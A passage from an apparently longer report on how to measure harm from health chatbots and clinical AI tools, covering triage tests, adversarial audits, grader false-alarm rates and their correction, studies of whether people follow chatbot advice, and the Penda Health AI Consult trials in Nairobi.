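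Whether such an answer is an error is partly a clinical dispute. A physician on the replication team, who labelled a sample of answers without seeing the grades, considered C appropriate and safe for the two sampled answers to the symptoms-only emergencies, and did not agree with the original team that the asthma patient needed D. One physician's opinion is weak evidence against three who worked from published guidelines and agreed closely with each other. A patient may also read "get seen today" and stop before the part about ketones. Still, advice to be seen today and to go to hospital under stated conditions is a much smaller error than advice to wait two days, even though both can be labelled C.

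Each format also produced new answers, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the measured rate is sensitive to format.

They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, so their 17% is not a corrected version of the original 52%. The closest match in the Mount Sinai data is the standard versions of the four emergencies, of which ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. Even this comparison is weak, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma patient in 15 of 16 versions, all but the standard one.

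The replication only partly supports the lower-bound argument. Under-triage rose to 50% when the messages and answers became more natural, but most of the rise came with the free-text answers. When the models had to answer with a letter, patient-style wording made little difference (21% against 17%). The rewritten messages also kept every fact, so the replication didn't test the incomplete messages that the argument is about.

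Neither team let the conversation continue. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages said the patient might need more urgent care, depending on something the patient was to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who re-ran the Mount Sinai evaluation and allowed follow-up questions. In that test, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a follow-up question protects a patient only if the patient answers it and then gets the right advice. To measure whether patients would get the right advice after answering, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask its questions before anyone scores its recommendation.

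### Questions chosen to strain a chatbot

A sample of questions is representative if it matches what people ask, and adversarial if researchers chose the questions to provoke failures. In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an adversarial audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues of chatbots' answers to health questions. In February 2025, five chatbots each answered 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers and found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the audit, *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

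BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines an answer as problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with ineffective treatment or come to harm. Advice to buy a useless but harmless supplement could therefore count. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards it. They concede that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

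Jeukendrup, a co-author of the audit, defends its method in *When AI gets health questions wrong*. He argues that researchers have to test chatbots under pressure because real people ask questions shaped by confusion, fear, headlines and prior beliefs. That is a good reason to include such questions, but the resulting 50% could estimate the rate in ordinary use only if ordinary users asked only questions of this kind.

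Suppose a chatbot gives problematic answers to 50% of straining questions and 5% of ordinary ones. If one real question in ten is straining, the overall rate is 9.5%. If one in a hundred is, the rate is about 5.5%. An adversarial test measures only the 50% rate, so the 5% rate and the share of straining questions have to come from a sample of real conversations.

Adversarial tests are better for finding faults. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000, whereas a tester who suspects the fault can test for it directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* takes this approach to mental health. Its simulated users have a clinical profile and an instruction to engage the chatbot in a way likely to draw out a concerning reply. A failure rate from such an audit describes how the chatbot performs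 with that kind of user.

Question format also affected the results of the BMJ Open audit. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the rest. The open-ended questions typically asked for lists, and a longer list gives a chatbot more chances to include a bad item. A different mix of open-ended and closed questions would have changed the audit's headline figure.

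Gentler tests have produced much lower rates. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths at their default settings. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. These tests covered different subjects from the BMJ Open audit, applied different criteria and used mostly newer models, so the questions alone may not explain the lower rates.

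The share of flagged answers can change with the criterion, even when the answers are the same. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13% of Llama's as unsafe. The study also counted "problematic" answers, a broader criterion that raised the rates to 21.6% for Claude and 43.2% for Llama, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

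### When harmful answers are rare

In a representative sample, truly harmful answers may be rare. Most flags can then be false alarms even if the grader is very good.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. Suppose both are 96%, and that 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, meaning that careful experts would call them dangerous. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are not. The grader flags 96 of the harmful answers and 3,996, or 4%, of the harmless ones. This gives 4,092 flags, a flag rate of about 4.1%, but only 96 of those flags, or 2.3%, are correct.

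That last percentage is the grader's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. It depends heavily on how common harmful answers are:

| Truly harmful answers | Flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 73% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Checking a grader on adversarial material can make its flags look more reliable than they will be on everyday conversations, where harmful answers are rarer. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians judged about a quarter of the ratings to show high potential for harm. On a batch like that, a grader with 96% sensitivity and specificity would be right in 88% of its flags. On conversations in which one answer in a thousand was harmful, about 98% of the same grader's flags would be wrong.

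When harm is this rare, the flag rate is also a poor measure of changes in safety. If the company halves the number of harmful answers from 100 to 50, the flag rate falls only from 4.09% to 4.05%. If the chatbot stays the same but the grader gets worse and catches only 48 of the 100 harmful answers, the rate falls to 4.04%, which would look the same on a weekly chart as the improvement in safety.

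### Recovering the true rate

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can remove the false alarms from the total. The flag rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

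In the example, this is (0.04092 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.96 − 1), or 0.00092 / 0.92, which is 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for automated graders. A grader's error rates are unknown in advance, so people first have to label a calibration set of answers that the grader has also rated. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

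When harm is rare, the specificity estimate has to be very precise. If the analyst in the example assumes a specificity of 97% when it is really 96%, the corrected rate is 1.2%, nearly twelve times too high. If the analyst assumes 95.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes these negative estimates, which occur whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms. A similar error in sensitivity has little effect. Assuming 90% instead of 96% changes the corrected rate from 0.1% to 0.107%.

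Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty, which can be used to work out how many human labels the correction would need. With 1,000 answers that people have confirmed to be harmless, the estimate of 0.1% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, even if the grader has rated millions of answers. Shrinking the margin to 0.05 points would take roughly 700,000 such labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare chatbots that are right 60% or 80% of the time, but it is too wide to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

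*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set as on everything else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to reviews of scientific papers. Its calibration set contained no comparisons between two human reviewers, so the paper calls using the same error rates for those comparisons "a plausible but untested assumption". A company that calibrates its grader on tidy exam questions and then applies it to users' rambling messages makes the same assumption, probably with less justification.

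Having people check random samples of the flagged and unflagged answers is often more efficient. If experts read 1,000 of the 4,092 flagged answers in the example, they should find about 23 that are truly harmful, or 2.3%. Multiplying this by the flag rate gives 0.094% of all answers, with a margin of about 0.04 percentage points. This estimate is far more precise than the correction with the same number of labels, and it requires no assumption about specificity.

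But this figure covers only harm in the answers that the grader flagged, so experts also have to read some of the unflagged ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a grader for AI agents that handle transactions detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing on one data set. When a grader flags nothing, experts have nothing to confirm, and the Rogan-Gladen formula returns zero or less however many defects there are.

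Checking unflagged answers takes a lot of reading. In the example, only 4 of the 95,908 unflagged answers are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 will almost always contain none. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only rates above about 0.3%, so the grader could still have missed nearly 290 harmful answers, three times as many as it caught. To lower that limit to 0.01%, the experts would have to read about 30,000 unflagged answers and find none harmful. They can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the answers on risky subjects, such as drug doses, and a smaller share of the rest, as long as they weight the results to match the original proportions.

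## Whether people act on the advice they receive

Uptake, the share of people who act on the advice they receive, was 40% in the invented example of a million chatbot answers. Halving it would have halved the injuries, so it affects the final count as much as the flag rate does. None of the rating studies or triage tests described so far measured it.

Researchers can measure uptake in several ways. In the case of the woman whose chatbot told her to take her weekly methotrexate every day, they could show volunteers that answer and ask whether they would follow it, which would measure stated intentions. They could instead have volunteers play the patient, question a chatbot themselves and settle on a dose, which would measure simulated choices. They could also ask real patients a few weeks later what they did, which would yield self-reports, or count the patients' remaining tablets, which would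 yield observed behaviour.

Stated intentions are easy to collect, but they don't commit the volunteer to anything and may only show what sounds sensible. A simulated choice also captures misunderstandings that arise in a conversation, though the volunteer isn't ill or frightened and has no medicine box labelled "weekly" to check. Self-reports are about real actions, but people forget, and some will claim to have followed advice because they think the researcher hopes they did. Counting the tablets a person has left avoids these problems, but none of the studies below has a comparable measure for problems in people's own lives.

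### Stated actions in 2018

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports a study done before chatbots ran on large language models. The researchers had 54 people ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. One problem was what to take for a headache when the person also has asthma, a nut allergy and a prescription for a blood thinner. Participants asked in their own words, as many times as they needed, until they either named an action they would take or gave up.

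Participants named an action in 168 of 394 tasks. An internist and a pharmacist judged that 49 of these actions (29%) could have harmed the patient, including 27 (16%) that could have been fatal.

The clinicians rated what people intended to do, so their ratings are closer to a measure of injury than a flag on an answer is. The clinicians also caught problems that someone rating only the answers would have missed. In one case, the assistant's spoken answer was correct but too long to take in, and the participant acted on part of it. In others, the assistant gave incomplete or wrong information in reply to a good question.

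The 29% figure is still a pessimistic measure of potential harm. Bickmore and colleagues wrote the medication and emergency tasks so that a wrong action could be dangerous, and they told the two clinicians to assume the worst case, including that the patient might repeat the action over time. The study had no control group, so it does not show how many participants would have chosen equally dangerous actions without an assistant.

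Later retellings also changed the denominator. The 29% is a share of completed tasks, but *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* describes it as a share of queries. A task typically took several queries. The 49 harmful actions come to 12% of all 394 tasks.

### Good answers that people did not use

A chatbot's answers can also be better than the decisions people make with them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider.

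Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. People in the control group mostly used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better on level of care than the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

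Much of the loss happened inside the conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The remaining failures occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Even with GPT-4o, which mentioned one least often, participants failed to list a relevant condition in nearly half of the cases where the model had mentioned one.

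Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

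Participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, and participants included 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some participants noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

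A rater who saw only the models' answers to the full scenarios would have expected better decisions than people actually made. Most people in the control group also chose the wrong level of care, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, so the wrong decisions are not evidence that the models did harm.

Having a second language model play the user, as researchers sometimes do to avoid recruiting people, is a poor way to estimate uptake. When Bean and colleagues tried it, their simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients' success in a given scenario also did not predict how often people named a relevant condition in it.

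The study ran between August and October 2024, so the three models are old. Newer ones may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out, although Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical tests will carry over to real users. The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who really had the worst headache of their life might describe it more fully, or might be too ill to type.

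Doctors also leave good advice unused. In a randomised experiment by Wu and colleagues, 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases from the team's NOHARM benchmark. They worked on two cases without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with anything they liked. The team scored the plans with the same list of rated actions and automated grader that it used for the language models.

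Physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they had access to AI, but plans written with GPT-5.4 still scored below those of leading models working alone. Some physicians never opened the chat window, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also thought of good actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

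This result is striking because the combined plans would have included the model's bad suggestions too. The grader's strictness about omissions also affects it, since a physician may have thought a suggestion too obvious to write down. The experiment measured which suggestions appeared in the written plans, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a patient.

### A trial of personal advice

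In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked people whether they had followed a chatbot's advice in their own lives. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether GPT-4o had instructions to stress safety, whether it had instructions to give concrete advice, and whether it had information about the participant. The ninth group, a control, talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

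To avoid exposing anyone to harmful advice, the team built an automated grader to detect it. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated about 6,700 sample answers on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement was poor, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the subject. The team excluded the least consistent experts' ratings, removed the answers on which the others still disagreed, and trained a small language model on the remaining 6,274.

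The finished grader told safe answers from harmful ones with 96% accuracy in a test of fairly clear cases. The test excluded answers with the middle rating of 2, and the team had already removed the disputed ones. When the grader had to give the exact rating, it was right 70% of the time.

During the trial, the grader checked each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it. If the grader flagged a message, GPT-4o had to write a new one. The researchers read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have seen at least one such message. The share of people is about ten times the share of messages because each conversation contained many messages, so readers need to know which one a study reports. Neither figure includes harmful messages that the grader missed, since the researchers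 reviewed only the flagged ones.

Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had only talked about hobbies. GPT-4o gave the control group suggestions too, so someone who tried a new board game could report following its advice. Some may also have said yes out of politeness. These figures do not measure how many people did something they wouldn't have done anyway. For example, a person who was already planning to see a doctor, and whom GPT-4o encouraged to go, could truthfully report following its advice.

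Giving GPT-4o personal information raised reported uptake from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructions to stress safety or to be concrete made no clear difference.

Participants were no more cautious when more was at stake. Automated graders estimated how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice in the higher-stakes categories. Luettgau and colleagues argue that developers should therefore build in strong safeguards and not rely on users' judgement. Their concern is reasonable, but they also report that most participants asked about fairly low-stakes issues. Following high-stakes advice, such as a suggestion to change jobs, is also not a mistake if the advice is sound.

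The advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the gap had disappeared by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% of participants in each group had meaningfully worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. Because the rates were similar, the trial gives no sign that the advice caused these cases, which would have been easy to blame on the chatbot without a control group.

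The filter intercepted all the harmful messages, so the trial measured how often people followed advice only for the messages that got through, most of which were presumably sensible. The resulting figure, 75.6%, also applies to whole conversations. A participant who tried one suggestion and ignored five others could report having followed the advice, and a harmful message might have been among the five. Multiplying 75.6% by the 22 people who would have seen a harmful message gives about 17, but for these reasons that is not a reliable estimate of how many would have acted on one.

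The trial's other limits matter most for vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot over long periods, the group safety researchers worry about most. Each participant had a single session, after a warning to treat the advice with caution, and the sample came from the general population. Luettgau and colleagues say their results are hard to extend to that vulnerable group. They also acknowledge that participants may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

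### Whether people reject wrong advice

To estimate injuries, we need to know how often people follow dangerous advice, which may be less often than they follow advice in general. Participants in the UK trial were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is weak evidence against this. But surprising advice isn't necessarily bad, and the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was.

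In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, heartburn, a child's fever and a headache with disturbed vision. The advice was accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five. Participants said whether they thought the advice was accurate and whether they would follow it or seek a second opinion.

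The share of participants who believed the inaccurate advice ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for the headache. For chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal, 27% believed it and another 31% were undecided. Across all the exchanges, people judged the accurate advice to be accurate 75% of the time and the inaccurate advice to be accurate 23% of the time. Thirty percent also rejected one of the accurate answers about a child's fever.

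If people's actions followed the same pattern, they would act on wrong advice about 30% as often as on right advice. With a general uptake of 40%, they would then act on about 12% of wrong answers. In the invented example, injuries attributable to flagged answers would fall from 60 to 18.

There are good reasons not to rely on this discount. Believing an answer is different from acting on it, and the participants were not ill. The researchers had an AI system write inaccurate answers on purpose, and these may be easier to spot than the mistakes a chatbot makes in ordinary use. No clinician checked which answers were accurate. All participants also saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have grown more suspicious over time.

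Disclaimers seem to be an unreliable safeguard. Denecke and Gabarron found that they had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Participants who felt confident about understanding health information, or who had used a chatbot for medical advice before, did not trust the answers significantly more or less than the others did.

Uptake may also grow as people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Participants said they were slightly more willing to accept and act on its suggestions with each session, whether or not the model had personal information about them. These are only intentions, stated right after each conversation, but they suggest that measuring a single session may understate uptake among regular users.

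On the last day, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. The model proposed new uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. People whose model had personal information accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. The researchers observed this behaviour directly, though in a very artificial task. They gave the test only once, so it cannot show whether five days of conversation had made people less critical.

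Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment on moral advice in which people seldom adopted advice that came with a bad justification. But chatbots can give fluent and plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so their users may often lack that warning sign.

### Surveys of acting on health advice

Surveys reach people with real health problems, but their questions about following advice differ too much for the answers to be averaged. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 online crowd workers about their sources of health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked the information. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites and social media. With so few chatbot users, the margin of error on the share who followed the advice is about 12 percentage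 points.

A survey by eHealth, which sells health insurance, produced a much higher figure. Almost two-thirds of the Americans who had asked AI tools for medical advice said they had acted on it without consulting a doctor, according to Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users*.

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked people whether they had followed up with a health professional after using AI for health advice, but not whether they had acted on the advice. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they had later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, 42% had followed up with a professional. The others did not necessarily act on the chatbot's advice. Some may have ignored it, and others may have asked about something that needed no doctor. But none of them followed up with a professional,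 who would have been among the people most likely to catch a mistake. A later KFF poll found that most people who use AI for health information are confident they can tell whether it is true, and that few check it.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in which nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. But people can find an answer helpful without acting on it, or find it helpful because it wrongly reassures them.

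Gallup's survey came closest to measuring a specific and possibly harmful action. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of it. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the full question, which was whether respondents had not seen a provider "you otherwise would have seen" because of the AI's information or advice.

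This wording relies on each respondent to make the counterfactual comparison. That is better than ignoring the comparison, but people may not know what they would have done. In the same survey, 14% of recent users gave being unable to pay for a doctor's visit as a reason for using AI, and 16% said they could not access a provider. Some of them might have stayed at home whatever advice they received.

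In the survey, 11% of recent users also reported receiving advice they believed was unsafe. They were probably least likely to follow this advice, and the figure leaves out anyone who mistook a dangerous answer for a good one.

Skipping a visit can be the right decision, for example when someone has a cold. In Gallup's survey, 19% of users said that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. The 14% who skipped a visit include people who did not need one along with anyone who stayed at home with a blood clot, and telling them apart would require medical records or an examination.

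## Measuring injury in trials

A trial can sometimes measure harm that a survey misses, because researchers follow what happens to people who use a system and compare them with similar people who don't.

A trial of the chatbot in the methotrexate example might randomly assign half of a group of patients with new prescriptions to use it. Before enrolling anyone, the researchers would write down which outcomes count as harm, such as a hospital stay within 90 days or a white cell count below a certain level. Otherwise they could look through dozens of results afterwards and report the ones that suited them. They would contact every patient on set dates, since someone in hospital with mouth ulcers may not think to report them. Reviewers would then read the records of each adverse event and judge whether the chatbot had contributed to it, a process called adjudication.

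Adjudication works best when the injury can be traced to the advice, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose and the patient overdoses. Reviewers could easily miss the chatbot's part in a heart attack that followed false reassurance, because people have heart attacks anyway. Comparing the two groups would detect both kinds of injury, but only if there were enough of them to distinguish from illness that would have occurred without the chatbot.

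### Errors as a stand-in for injuries

Injuries are rare, so many researchers count something more common, such as errors. A measure used in place of the outcome people care about is called a surrogate endpoint.

An error count predicts injuries only if the errors cause injuries and the errors that a system prevents are about as dangerous as the ones that remain. The system must also not affect patients in some other way, for instance by lengthening visits so that sick people wait longer. Finally, raters must spot errors equally well in both groups.

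Suppose clinicians make 1,000 errors, of which 50 are dangerous, and one in ten dangerous errors injures a patient. A new tool then prevents 170 trivial errors but introduces ten dangerous ones. Errors fall by 16%, but injuries rise from five to six.

### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes the officer types during a visit. It responds with a green tick, a yellow advisory or a red alert. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice. Patients never see the tool, so it is quite different from a chatbot that people consult alone.

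In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the results across 39,849 visits. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

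These errors were a weak guide to how patients felt. The published figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But when Penda phoned patients about a week later, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. Patients whose medication the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%). A patient may be content with an unnecessary antibiotic, and Korom and colleagues suspect that seeking care elsewhere depends on whether patients feel they got the medicine they needed.

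The raters also saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which a rater can judge only from what the clinician wrote down. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and an error count doesn't measure any effect this had on waiting patients.

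### How Penda reviewed two deaths

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report. During the ten-week study, they filed 12, five about patients seen without AI Consult and seven about patients seen with it. Reviewers judged whether there had been a lapse in care, how severe the event was, and whether the tool had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it.

Two of the reports concerned deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have AI Consult. Penda ran the tool for these clinicians without showing them its responses, and the log contained several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after seeing a clinician who did have the tool. AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check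 of the infant's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks. The reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

Korom and colleagues report that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. In three of them, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. They class these as failures to prevent harm, which is fair if the clinician would have done the same without the tool. But a green tick could reassure a clinician who would otherwise have looked the drug up. In the rated sample, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where AI Consult's final response on treatment was green.

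The safety reports are also a poor basis for comparing the two groups, because they depend on staff hearing about an injury and deciding to report it. A patient who died at home or in another hospital might be missing from them.

### The randomised trial

A team that included three of the same researchers then ran a formal trial at 16 Penda clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. They randomised the clinical officers rather than the patients, because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient will probably remember it with the next.

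The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event, which ranged from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death. The failure rate is therefore not an injury rate, because it counted a lingering cough the same as a death and some of the safety events were errors rather than injuries.

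Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. They lost touch with fewer than 1% of patients, far fewer than the 61% who had not answered Penda's routine calls. Of the lost patients, 61 were in the AI group and 29 in the control group. This imbalance is a small weakness, since seriously ill people may be harder to reach. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group, and a third settled disagreements.

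| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. For outcomes this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks. The interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals include 1, so neither result is statistically significant.

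In the first row, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio favours the tool. The two results can differ because the odds ratio is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, while at another only 90 of 675 were. If more of the AI group attended clinics where failures were common, the unadjusted rates would make the tool look worse than it was. At 14 of the 16 clinics, the individual estimate favoured the tool.

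News accounts of the trial reported different parts of this result. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* mentions a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Someone who read only one account could easily get the wrong idea of which group did better.

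There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial: 27 hospitalisations and six deaths. A study physician reviewed each one with the principal investigator, and the expert panel then made the final judgement that none were related to the tool.

The panel also read a selected set of 1,000 of the tool's outputs, all of which came with red alerts, and rated 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The same trial found no serious injuries attributed to the tool. These findings are compatible, partly because clinicians decided whether to follow the tool's advice. They fully followed it in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and disregarded it in 232.

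### Why better notes did not mean fewer failures

In the trial, as in the earlier study, physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly. Denniston, a co-author, says in the University of Birmingham's account that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change the outcome for very few patients. A child with a cold, for example, will usually recover whether or not the clinician prescribes an antibiotic.

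The tool may also have had a benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. Agweyu and colleagues planned to enroll enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

This is fairly good evidence that the tool did not make treatment failure much more common. The evidence on hospitalisation and death is much weaker, because the interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to a near doubling. If the trial's rates applied to all of Penda's visits, about 400,000 a year, the interval would run from about 1,000 fewer hospitalisations and deaths a year to nearly 1,400 more.

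Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless call the tool "safe" in the trial's abstract, but they warn in the discussion that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". To show that a tool is about as safe as usual care, researchers would need a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide beforehand how large an increase in harm they could accept and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they set no such limit in advance.

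### When a small trial finds no harm

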